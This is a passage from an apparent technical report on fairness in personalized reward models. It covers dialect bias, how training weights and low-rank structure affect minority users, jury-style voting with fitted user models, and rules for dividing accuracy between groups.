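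These differences don't necessarily change which response a user gets, because only the prompt varied. Suppose a standard English prompt gives a long answer a score of 1.7 and a short one 0.1, as in Anna's example. If the AAE version lowers both scores by 0.5, the difference is still 1.6 and the predicted chance that she prefers the long answer is still 83%. If it lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, the difference falls to 0.6 and the chance to 65%. An audit should therefore measure how dialect changes the difference between two responses to the same prompt. An equal shift in both scores matters only if the system compares scores across prompts or users, for example by rejecting every answer below a fixed threshold.

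### Other dialects and writing assistants

The problem extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects with standard German versions. Every model it tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias also affected the models' decisions about people. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. A note such as "speaks Bavarian" in a stored profile could therefore do more harm than the user's own messages. PersonaMem-v2 pointed to a similar reliance on stereotypes.

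Writing assistants can also change the evidence a system has about a user. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" to continue the AAE text "But I ain't doing no dishes". If a user accepts such a suggestion to save time, the system gets a new writing sample that is less like the user's own writing.

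The best evidence that suggestions have this effect concerns culture, not dialect. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, some with suggestions from GPT-4o and some without. Suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. For an email asking a boss for leave, which gave little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

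Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse. Grammar correction doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. Descriptions of the festival Diwali lost details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi and gained general phrases about family and happiness. (The statistical tests of similarity treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so they overstate the certainty.)

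The most important result for personalization may be that Indians accepted more of the suggestions than Americans did (25% versus 19%), but had to edit suggestions in more of their texts and gained less speed from each one they accepted. A system that learned from acceptance alone would rate the suggestions as better suited to Indians and keep making the same kind. Recording what users change afterwards would give it better evidence.

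### A paired-text audit

We found no study that directly tests how dialect affects a personalized reward model, so we can only infer that the findings of these studies apply to personalization. An audit could test this by changing only the dialect of a user's messages.

The auditor would start with messages and comparisons from AAE speakers and ask AAE speakers to write a standard English version of each message. The responses and the users' choices would stay the same. The auditor would then fit the user-specific part twice for each user, once from each version of the history, and test each fit on both versions of new prompts.

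| History | New prompts | What lower accuracy than in the first row would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | (baseline) |
| Standard | AAE | The system misreads the current request |
| AAE | Standard | The system learned less from the user's history |
| AAE | AAE | The total loss for someone who always writes in AAE |

Any rewording can change a prediction, so the audit also needs a second AAE wording and a second standard wording of each message. Repeating the audit with 5, 20 and 100 comparisons per user would show whether more feedback helps. The dialect mainly adds noise if the gap closes, whereas a gap that remains probably means the system is making consistent errors about the user.

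Because each comparison serves as its own control, the audit needs less data than a study of two separate groups. If switching to AAE makes 7% of correct predictions wrong and 3% of wrong ones right, both as shares of all comparisons, the net loss is 4 points, with a standard error of √((0.10 − 0.04²)/N) for N comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of one point. For the same precision, comparing AAE speakers with other users, at accuracies around 65%, would take about 4,500 comparisons from each group and would confuse the effect of dialect with differences in taste. Several comparisons from the same person aren't independent, so both figures are minimums.

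Planted preferences would be a sensible starting point. RBD's personal terms made no difference for real users, so there was no learned personalization for dialect to reduce. A researcher could attach known tastes to real AAE messages, check that the model learns them from the standard versions, and then measure how much it learns from the originals.

### Whether users want replies in their dialect

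Understanding a dialect and replying in it are separate abilities, and many speakers seem to want only the first. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) answer hard questions about short videos with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one writing in AAE and one in standard English. They trusted the standard English assistant more, found it less frustrating and accepted its suggestions slightly more often, though most of the effects were small. In a parallel experiment, 487 users of queer slang had no significant overall preference between standard English and their slang.

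The AAE suggestions were GPT-4 translations prepared in advance, so participants may have disliked GPT-4's imitation of the dialect more than the idea of getting suggestions in it. One said the AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another liked it because the answers "felt more like me talking".

Evidence conflicts on how well language models imitate African American English (AAE). *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models produced ungrammatical AAE and reinforced stereotypes. But in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave three models real examples to follow, and Black American annotators generally found the results believable and inoffensive. GPT-4o mini may have used too many AAE features. On a scale from −2 to 2 for containing such features, annotators gave its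 continuations of interviews 1.18 and the speakers' actual words 0.18.

Sandoval and colleagues also asked 104 Black Americans when they would want a system to use AAE. They tended to choose standard English for formal uses such as email and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Many wanted to switch between the two themselves. Automatic detection was more acceptable for completing text messages, where the system continues the user's own words. The same person may therefore want AAE in a text to a friend and standard English in an answer about taxes, and the system can't infer which they want from the dialect of their messages.

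A reward model can make the opposite mistake and treat dialect as a preference. The risk is greatest when it learns about people from samples of their writing. *PersRM-R1* (2025) is a personalized reward model trained and tested on writing-style data, because there was little other public data on individual users. Rewarding a response for resembling the user's style is reasonable when the system is drafting the user's own email, but in a chatbot it could give AAE speakers replies in AAE that they never asked for.

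Dialect could also affect predictions about things unrelated to language, such as how much detail a user wants. The paired audit can detect this if the auditor keeps the user's choices fixed, changes only the dialect of the history, and checks whether the predicted preference for detail changes consistently.

An operator might even do this deliberately, by shrinking new users towards the average of people who write like them. If dialect groups differ on average, that could lower the total error, for the same reason shrinkage worked for the baseball players. But an AAE speaker whose tastes differ from the group's average could start with a worse default than before, and would have to write differently to avoid it.

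## Calculating how much each user counts in training

Users who give little feedback, hold rare preferences or write in a minority dialect depend on parameters learned mostly from other people's comparisons. The training objective determines how much each person contributes to those parameters, and for simple models a short calculation gives the amount.

### Training weight in a pooled loss

Let user u supply nᵤ of the n comparisons in a dataset. The error on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to the user's actual choice. A pooled loss adds up these errors and divides by n. If Lᵤ is the average error on user u's own comparisons, then

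pooled loss = Σᵤ (nᵤ/n) Lᵤ.

A user's training weight is nᵤ/n, the user's share of all comparisons. A user with 200 comparisons counts twenty times as much as one with ten.

Eldagla and colleagues fit RBD with a pooled loss, so users with more comparisons count more. Bose and colleagues, whose LoRe model RBD extends, divide each user's errors by nᵤ before adding them up, so each of the N users has a weight of 1/N. The two formulas look almost identical, so an auditor has to read them closely and check the code. RBD's PRISM users had between 8 and 32 held-out comparisons each. If their training data varied as much, the most active users counted four times as much as the least active.

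Suppose every comparison sets a long answer against a short one. One group of users supplies 90% of the comparisons and picks the long answer 80% of the time. Another group supplies the other 10% and picks it 20% of the time. A shared model without user information learns the overall share:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now suppose that the second group makes up 30% of the users, and that its share of the data is small because the others give almost four times as much feedback each. If each person counts equally, the model learns

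0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Both versions give everyone the long answer, and the second group would need more than half of the total weight to change that. But the model's confidence is much lower at 0.62, so a user's own feedback can change its answer more easily.

The gap between the two results equals the covariance, across users, between the number of comparisons and the preference for long answers, divided by the average number of comparisons. The choice of weighting therefore matters only if people who give more feedback tend to want different things. An auditor can check this by averaging the raw choices twice, first giving each comparison equal weight and then giving each person equal weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports both averages for one of its statistics, and they differ by less than a point in every category.

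Other steps in the pipeline can change the weights even if this formula stays the same. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent systems replace the individual answers to each question with the majority vote before training. If enough people judge each pair in the example, the majority vote turns 0.74 into 1, and the second group no longer counts.

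Methods for cleaning up noisy data can have a similar effect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the comparison as it is, ½ removes its effect, and anything lower makes it count in favour of the response the user rejected. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and adjusts the minority that don't fit. A sincere user with unusual tastes supplies comparisons that don't fit, so the method could train on the opposite of what that user said.

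### What new users inherit

A new user has no weight in training but starts from the population default, which depends on how earlier users were weighted. On the −1 to +1 scale used in the shrinkage formula, a share of 0.74 corresponds to a default of +0.48, and a share of 0.62 to +0.24.

A newcomer who resembles the second group and picks the short answer 80% of the time has a mean of about −0.6. With k = 20, their estimate reaches zero after about 16 comparisons if the operator used the pooled loss, and after about 8 if each person counted equally. The newcomer has to give about twice as much feedback under the pooled loss because it weights earlier users by how much feedback they gave.

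### Which response the default favours

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for learning preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. With two responses, the default favours the one that wins more than half of the weighted choices. With three or more, Bradley-Terry training without user information follows the Borda count, which scores each response by the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

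The proof is short. Let every response y have its own freely adjustable reward r(y). At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

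Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF. The identity requires unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs of responses, and a model that can give each response any reward. In pooled data, choosing a random annotator means choosing a random comparison, so people who give more feedback count more.

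Suppose 60% of comparisons come from people who rank the vaccine answers long, medium, short, and 40% from people who rank them medium, short, long. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Response | Against long | Against medium | Against short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Short | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The medium answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of the choices favour the long answer over either alternative. If the second group supplied less than a third of the comparisons, the long answer would get the highest reward.

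The result also depends on which responses the developers include in the comparisons. If long and medium answers are equally common, the medium answer wins only when short answers make up more than a fifth of all candidates. Adding paraphrases of the short answer can therefore change the winner, even though the short answer is almost nobody's first choice.

This sensitivity also appears in real opinions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) estimated the rewards of political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

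The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from rich families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is a small convenience for the majority and a serious loss for the students who need the money. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every response, but disagreement over mentioning Pell Grants follows a different pattern.

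### What changes when the system knows who is answering

More anonymous data doesn't solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population in which nobody cares which response they get and one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences would both choose each response 50% of the time.

An auditor can begin to distinguish indifferent people from firm partisans by asking everyone the same question twice. Indifferent people repeat their first answer half the time, while firm partisans always do. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for it. With good personal reward models, an operator could instead average the rewards directly, provided they are on a common scale.

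With enough data and a flexible enough personalized model, each user gets their own ranking. But the Borda result applies, at least approximately, to any part of the system trained without data on who answered, such as P-RLHF's e₀.

Real reward models also can't set the reward for each response independently, because a single set of parameters scores every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this restriction, a linear model on fixed features can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the fit gives priority to differences that affect the loss more. The same priority affects which differences between users a personalized model represents.

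### One direction for two kinds of difference

Suppose 95 users differ from the default only in how long they like their answers, half of them by +a and half by −a (roughly, since 95 is odd). Another five differ only in how much they care about citations, by +b or −b. The model has one direction for representing differences, and each user can have any positive or negative amount of it. If the direction makes an angle θ with the length axis, the squared error that it removes is

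95a² cos²θ + 5b² sin²θ.

Since cos²θ and sin²θ add up to one, this is a weighted average of 95a² and 5b², and the best choice is simply the larger of the two. The citation group gets the direction only if 5b² > 95a², which means

b > √19 × a ≈ 4.4a.

The five users' differences must be more than 4.4 times as strong as everyone else's. Otherwise the direction represents length alone, and the model treats these five users as if they had no views on citations, however much feedback they give.

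A group with 5% of the training weight moves the default, which is an average, 5% of the way towards its own view, but it may have no effect at all on a single direction. The required ratio is the square root of the larger group's training weight divided by the smaller group's. With the earlier weights of 90% and 10% it is 3, and with 70% and 30% it is about 1.5. If the five citation users also each gave half as much feedback as the others, a pooled loss would raise their required ratio from 4.4 to 6.2.

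A second direction would solve the problem in this example, but differences within the larger group may take up that one too. If the 95 users also differ in how formal they like their answers, independently of their length preferences and half as strongly, the citation group gets the second direction only if b > 2.2a.

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) prove a similar result for recommender systems. Their model keeps only the strongest patterns from a table of users and items. If the minority likes entirely different items from the majority and all its patterns fall below the cutoff, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item they don't like.

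They also show that majority users can fix this by deliberately engaging with a niche item, which lifts its pattern above the cutoff. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, they had 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers add niche books to their shelves. Recommendations improved for the niche readers, even though their own tastes and data stayed the same, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

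The threshold of 4.4 applies to squared error. It is a fair approximation for comparisons when preferences are weak, but strong preferences help a small group less with comparisons than with squared error. A model that guesses has an average error of ln 2, or about 0.69, per comparison. The error can't fall below zero, so learning about citations reduces it by at most 0.69 per comparison from the five users. If the other 95 choose their preferred length 73% of the time, learning about length reduces the error by about 0.11 per comparison from them. With equal data from everyone, the total reductions are proportional to 95 × 0.11 = 10.5 for length and at most 5 × 0.69 = 3.5 for citations. In this case the model uses the direction for length however strongly the five users feel about citations, because a comparison records only which response someone chose.

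### Why the sign of a weight matters

The rules for user weights can matter as much as the number of directions. Because LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to one, a model with a single basis reward gives every user a weight of 1 and isn't personalized. RBD's weights can be positive or negative, so the same direction can raise the reward for one user and lower it for another.

Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe and RBD on their artificial users, whose tastes were often opposed. With one basis reward, LoRe predicted 50.9% of the choices correctly, about the same as guessing, and RBD predicted 89.0%. With two, LoRe reached 88.8%. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needed twice the capacity to represent opposed tastes. The second basis reward lets it store both a direction v and its opposite −v, which covers the same preferences as one direction with a signed weight.

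With one basis reward, only the sign of a user's weight affects which response scores higher, so the model can only sort users into two groups with opposite preferences. Signed weights must have worked so well in this test because the planted tastes lay mostly along one axis. They wouldn't have helped the citation group above, whose tastes lay along a different axis from everyone else's.

The extra freedom also allows a user's total weight to be negative, which reverses every prediction the model makes for that user. This happened in 13 of 1,000 user fits when Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD with one basis reward to the real Community Alignment users. Such reversals are about the worst error a model can make about a person, so an auditor should look for them, even though they were too rare here to affect average accuracy.

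More capacity didn't help on that dataset either. With one basis reward, LoRe was only 0.4 points less accurate than the underlying reward model, but the 3-point loss from memorizing its training data appeared with five or more. An operator can't assume that the extra capacity of a larger basis will go to underserved users.

It is also hard to tell from the parameters which users a basis serves. In RBD, one can mix the columns of the shared matrix and adjust the user weights to match without changing any prediction. The columns therefore have no fixed meaning, and an auditor who wants to know whether the model represents a group has to test its predictions for that group.

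### Training weight, influence and benefit

A user can have a large training weight and still have little influence on the shared parameters. In the example with two groups, each comparison pulls the shared prediction towards the user's choice, in proportion to how far off the prediction was. When the prediction is 0.74, the average pull of a comparison is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 in the first group and 0.20 − 0.74 = −0.54 in the second. Multiplying these by the groups' training weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives +0.054 and −0.054, which cancel out, so training stops there.

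So a comparison from the second group has nine times as much influence on the default as one from the first. A user who picks the long answer exactly 74% of the time would not move the default, even if they supplied half of all the data.

The simplest way to measure a group's influence is to retrain without its data. Removing the second group raises the prediction from 0.74 to 0.80, and removing the first instead lowers it to 0.20. Retraining a large language model would take a lot of computation, but Eldagla and colleagues could fit RBD to 200 users in about three minutes on an ordinary processor, after computing the numbers that describe each response.

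Users can benefit from the shared part without counting in its training. RBD's shared part improved accuracy by 3.0 points for the Community Alignment users it was trained on and by 2.9 points for 60 others who had no training weight. Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 users into two halves and trained a model on each. For users in one half, the shared part trained on their own half was right 67.2% of the time, and the one trained on the other half was right 67.0% of the time. On average, it hardly mattered whether someone's own data had gone into the shared part, though that average could hide a small group for whom it did matter.

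Equal training weights don't guarantee equal quality. Zhao and colleagues' simulated users all gave the same amount of feedback, so the pooled loss already counted each person equally, yet P-RLHF worked less well for the minority. The minority's preferences carried less total weight in the loss because fewer people shared them or because they conflicted with what most people chose.

### When fitted user models vote

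The quality of a user model matters more when it is used in decisions that affect other people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model suggests several answers and a jury of personalized reward models votes on them. Each juror represents a real person and ranks the answers by that person's predicted reward, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the operator recruits new people and fits their weights to the existing basis rewards, without retraining the rest.

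This has advantages over pooled training. Each juror casts one ballot, however many comparisons the person gave, and the operator can inspect the ballots and the rule. Because ballots are rankings, differences in reward scale between people don't matter. Freedman also allows negative weights, so jurors can hold opposite views.

But Freedman's formula for learning the basis rewards is a pooled loss, so people who gave more feedback still have more influence over which differences the ballots can express. In the earlier example with 95 and five users, the five would each get a vote, but their models would not represent citations, so their votes would depend on length, which these users don't care about. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* partly addresses the underlying problem.

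*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) ranks AI models from users' votes in a way that guarantees large like-minded groups some representation, but only if the operator can choose which comparisons each user sees. Providing the same guarantee with existing data, where some users have given far more comparisons than others, remains an open problem.

Freedman tested the voting system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values were weighted mixes of six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted jurors ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way the simulated people would have. The test was easy because the basis rewards were the same six concerns that defined the people, so none of them could have a value that the basis left out.

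The voting rule also mattered, mostly for mixed juries. On a question about gender equality, a jury drawn evenly from the three centuries usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer under two rules and the 20th-century jury's favourite under two others.

Freedman proves a limit on how far a jury's values can be from the population's. The limit is the sum of three terms: the average error in the jurors' fitted weights, the sampling error from using a finite jury, and the change in values since the jurors gave their feedback. A larger jury reduces only the sampling error.

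The average in the first term can hide a badly modelled minority. Each juror's error is the distance between an arrow of length 1 for the fitted weights and another for the true weights, so it is at most 2. If the fitted weights of 5% of jurors pointed in exactly the wrong direction, the term would rise by 0.1, the same as if every juror's weights were off by about six degrees. The limit also leaves out any preference that the basis rewards can't represent, because it measures each person only by the closest match those rewards allow.

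A small bias in the models can change the result of a close vote. Suppose 52 of 100 people want a short answer and 48 want a long one. The default favours long answers, so the models get 15% of the first group wrong and 3% of the second. The expected number of votes for the short answer is

52 × 0.85 + 48 × 0.03 ≈ 46,

and the long answer wins, although 91% of the ballots are correct.

Something similar happens when language models stand in for real voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models profiles of American election survey respondents, with details such as age, education and ideology, and asked how each person had voted. The models had not been fitted to anyone's past choices. For the 2020 election, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 85% of individual votes, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was only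 3 points off. But its estimate was 10.6 points too low for men and 13.5 points too high for Native Americans, although the survey included only 89 Native Americans.

Repeating the question didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the error for Native Americans. These errors couldn't be detected from accuracy alone. If a model is right about 85% of a group, its prediction of the group's vote share can be exactly right, if the mistakes cancel out, or 15 points off, if they all go the same way. An audit of a voting system should therefore compare each group's predicted vote share with its real one.

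Shirali and colleagues think that trained models shouldn't represent people's collective preferences, even when the estimates are sound, because patterns in behaviour don't necessarily reflect people's interests or values. The case for using such models is strongest when someone would otherwise have no vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes models that learn from people's past votes and vote for them when they are absent. But people who are often absent have the shortest voting records, so the delegates that vote most often will have the least evidence about the people they represent.

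## Judging whether a gap is acceptable and choosing a rule for dividing quality

An audit can measure a quality gap and trace its causes, but someone still has to decide whether the gap is acceptable. The DSP experiments by Zhao and colleagues are a good test case because they include several models trained on data from the same 500 simulated users. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

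| Model | Minority (15% of users) | Majority (85%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 31.47 | 78.76 | 71.67 |
| P-RLHF | 69.67 | 78.40 | 77.09 |
| P-RLHF with regularization | 69.13 | 78.98 | 77.50 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 72.73 | 76.38 | 75.83 |
| PAFO | 74.47 | 78.72 | 78.08 |
| P-RLHF, then training on the minority alone | 82.73 | 49.41 | 54.41 |

Reweighting makes errors on the minority's comparisons count more in training. Regularization adds a penalty meant to reduce disparities between users, but here it slightly widened the gap. PAFO trains a separate model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce their judgments.

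### Whether the gap is a choice

The argument that the gap is a choice starts from this table. An operator who releases P-RLHF could have used the comparisons already collected to build a model that serves the minority better and the majority worse. Keeping the existing training weights therefore determines how well each group fares, even if nobody discussed it. Developers who didn't know about the alternatives may have an excuse, but they lose it once they have seen the table in an audit.

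The mathematics of training supports this argument. Let U_g measure how well a model serves group g, and let ∇U_g be the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve U_g fastest. Suppose nobody can improve the model for one group without making it worse for another. Zhao and colleagues rely on a known result that there are then positive weights α_g, adding up to one, for which

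Σ_g α_g ∇U_g = 0.

Each group pulls the parameters in the direction that would improve the model for that group. These pulls cancel out when weighted, and the weights show how much each group's pull counted, even if nobody chose them. If no weights make the pulls cancel, some small change to the parameters would improve the model for every group.

The opposing case is also strong. A personalized model gives each user their own responses, so a short answer for Ben takes nothing away from Anna, whereas money given to one person from a shared budget is lost to the others. An operator also can't hand out accuracy that nobody knows how to achieve. If a user has given only two comparisons, no choice of training weights will reveal what that person wants, and the resulting errors reflect missing information rather than a judgment about the user. Personalization may even have helped the people it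 seems to shortchange. P-RLHF, for example, more than doubled the DSP minority's accuracy, so an operator who refused to release it until the gap had closed would have kept minority users on a much worse model.

Separate responses don't remove the conflict, however, because users still share parameters. With reweighting, the minority gained 3 points and the majority lost 2, so there was some trade-off between the groups. But PAFO did better than P-RLHF for both groups, so part of the gap under P-RLHF benefited neither group.

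The argument about missing data is right where data really are missing. It explains little of the gap on DSP, where minority users gave as much feedback as everyone else. For any gap, an operator can ask how much of it known methods could remove with the data available. Only that part is a choice about training. (What to show a user who has given no data is a separate choice.)

P-RLHF's improvement over a single shared model is a good reason to prefer it to no personalization, but doesn't show that it treats the minority better than other personalized models would. That reason also doesn't apply to VPL and GPO on PersonalLLM, where both left the minority worse off.

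If an alternative exists, the operator owes users a justification for the gap, and there may well be a good one. The alternative might require too much computation, or it might harm the majority more than it helps the minority.

### Preference externalities

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets, where nobody decides what each group will get. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, argues that because of fixed costs, people's satisfaction as consumers depends on how many others in the same market share their tastes. Someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too.

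New customers can also make existing ones worse off. In one of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people buy only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller can survive. Then five people arrive who buy only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple seller with five and forces it to close. The people who eat only apples get nothing, although their number and tastes haven't changed. If a seller needed only one customer, both fruits would remain available.

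Something similar can happen in a low-rank reward model, as when the five users who cared about citations lost out to the 95 who cared about length. Like-minded users help one another because their comparisons support the same direction. A design that let the model represent preferences held by fewer users would be the counterpart of lower fixed costs.

Waldfogel looked for these effects in 246 American radio markets. Just over half of Black listening went to two formats that made up less than 2.5% of other people's listening. An additional million Black residents was associated with about seven more stations aimed at Black listeners, while an additional million white residents was associated with 0.6 fewer. Growth in the Black population was also associated with fewer stations aimed at white listeners. The published version, Waldfogel (2003), is more cautious. It describes the effects across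 groups as much smaller than those within groups, and as not consistently rising or falling. The evidence that people benefit from having others with similar tastes in their market is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people with different tastes harm them.

*Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* extends the argument to newspapers, where additional readers can also change the content of an existing paper. A shared reward model is closer to this case, because users can be worse off without any product disappearing.

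*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) uses an example to show that a smaller choice for the minority doesn't prove bias. A market has 1,000 majority consumers and 500 minority consumers, and each group uses only products aimed at it. A group's first product attracts a quarter of its members, and each further product attracts half as many new customers as the one before. Each product costs 100 to provide and earns 1 per customer, and all products for a group share its customers equally. If companies enter as long as they can cover their costs, the majority gets four products and the minority gets one.

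The majority's fourth product adds about 31 customers. A second product for the minority would cost the same and add about 62, so a planner who counted everyone equally would provide three products for the majority and two for the minority. The majority would still do better, with 44% of its members buying something against 38% of the minority, but the gap would be much smaller than under the market's division, where the figures are 47% and 25%. Keeping the market's division makes sense only for a planner who counts a majority consumer at least twice as much as a minority consumer.

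Berry and colleagues applied this reasoning to 127 radio markets and estimated that the mix of stations implicitly gave white listeners two to three times as much weight as Black listeners. This could happen without anyone being hostile to Black listeners. An operator can do the same calculation for a reward model by finding the weights that would make the current model the best choice.

### Six rules for dividing quality

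Let a_g be a model's accuracy for group g, p_g the group's share of all users, and a*_g the highest accuracy any available model achieves for that group. The last column of this table shows whether each rule favours P-RLHF with or without reweighting.

| Rule | Formula | Choice on DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Maximize Σ p_g a_g | P-RLHF |
| Worst-off first | Maximize the smallest a_g | Reweighting |
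| Extra weight for the worse off | Maximize Σ p_g f(a_g), where f rises more and more slowly | P-RLHF, unless the extra weight is very large |
| Minimum standard | Maximize the average, subject to a_g ≥ c for every group | Depends on c |
| Smallest maximum regret | Minimize the largest a*_g − a_g | Reweighting |
| Pareto improvement | Make a change only if no a_g falls and at least one rises | Keep whichever model is already in use |

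The main attraction of maximizing the average is that it counts every user equally, but it lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. If the minority is 15% of users, a one-point gain for the majority justifies any loss to the minority of less than 5.7 points.

Putting the worst-off first has the opposite fault. Under this rule, an operator would choose reweighting even if the minority gained a tenth of a point and the majority lost three points. The rule can also concentrate effort on people whom nobody can help much. In the earlier example where Ben answers carelessly, no model can predict more than 68% of his choices. He would remain the worst-off user whatever the operator did, and the rule would delay a much larger possible improvement for Anna.

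Giving extra weight to the worse off is a compromise between these two rules. Suppose a user's weight is proportional to 1/m^ε, where m is the margin by which the model beats guessing. With ε = 1, a minority user on DSP counts about 1.3 times as much as a majority user, which isn't nearly enough to justify reweighting. That would take an ε of about 5, and a user with half of someone else's margin would then count 32 times as much. Such a high ε is needed because P-RLHF already beats guessing by about 20 points for the minority, compared with 28 for the majority. The required ε also depends heavily on how the auditor measures quality, and would be about 16 if m were accuracy itself instead of the margin over guessing. The margin-based formula also breaks down for any group whose accuracy is below 50%, as the minority's was without personalization.

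A minimum standard is the easiest rule to explain and to put into a company policy, but the level is hard to choose. At 65%, both models pass, and P-RLHF is chosen for its higher average. At 70%, only reweighting passes. P-RLHF misses by a third of a point, but the standard error of the minority's accuracy is 1.2 points, so it isn't clear that P-RLHF fails. At 75%, no model in the DSP table passes for both groups, so the operator needs another rule. Once every group passes, the rule gives no reason to reduce the remaining gap.

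A group's regret is how far its accuracy falls below a*_g, the best accuracy available for that group. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) combine models for different types of people into one by minimizing the largest regret. On DSP, the best available accuracy is 82.73% for the minority and 78.98% for the majority. The larger of the two groups' regrets is 13.1 percentage points for P-RLHF, 10.0 for reweighting and 8.3 for PAFO.

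Under this rule, the choice between two models can depend on a third that nobody intends to use. Suppose someone trained a model that predicted 90% of the majority's choices and was useless for the minority. The majority's regret would rise to 11.6 points under P-RLHF and 13.6 under reweighting. P-RLHF would now have the smaller maximum regret, although neither model had changed for any user. An operator may also not know which types of people to calculate regret for. Chidambaram and colleagues show that when each user supplies limited data, comparisons of two responses can't identify users' hidden preferences, even with infinitely many users, but rankings of three or more responses can.

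Pareto improvements are the least controversial changes, because no group can object to them. But an operator who accepted only strict Pareto improvements could not have replaced the unpersonalized model with P-RLHF on DSP, because the majority lost 0.36 points while the minority gained 38. Even PAFO would fail this test, since its accuracy for the majority was 0.04 points below the unpersonalized model's, or about four comparisons in 8,500. Any sensible operator would ignore a loss that small. But deciding how large a loss to ignore means weighing one group against another, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

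Zhao and colleagues use the term "Pareto fairness" for a model that allows no further Pareto improvements. The name is misleading, because such a model can be very unequal. The model trained further on the minority alone had the highest minority accuracy in the table, so none of the other models is a Pareto improvement on it, yet it was no better than guessing for 85% of users. Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. The DSP majority combines the academic and business styles, and an improvement in its average could hide a loss for one of the two.

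### The break-even weight

Instead of picking a rule first, an operator can calculate how much each minority user would have to count for a proposed change to be worthwhile. Compared with P-RLHF, reweighting gains the minority 3.06 points and costs the majority 2.02. If w is the minority's total weight, the change is an improvement when

3.06w > 2.02(1 − w), or w > 2.02 / (3.06 + 2.02) ≈ 0.40.

The minority makes up only 15% of users, so each minority user has to count

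(0.85 × 2.02) / (0.15 × 3.06) ≈ 3.7

times as much as a majority user. The number of correct predictions makes this more concrete. Each user had 20 test comparisons, which gives 1,500 for the minority and 8,500 for the majority. Reweighting got 46 more of the minority's comparisons right and 172 fewer of the majority's, and 172/46 is 3.7.

Keeping P-RLHF instead of reweighting is therefore not evidence of bias against the minority, because that choice is consistent with counting everyone equally, and even with counting a minority user three times as much. In the radio estimates, by contrast, the existing division makes sense only if white listeners count for more.

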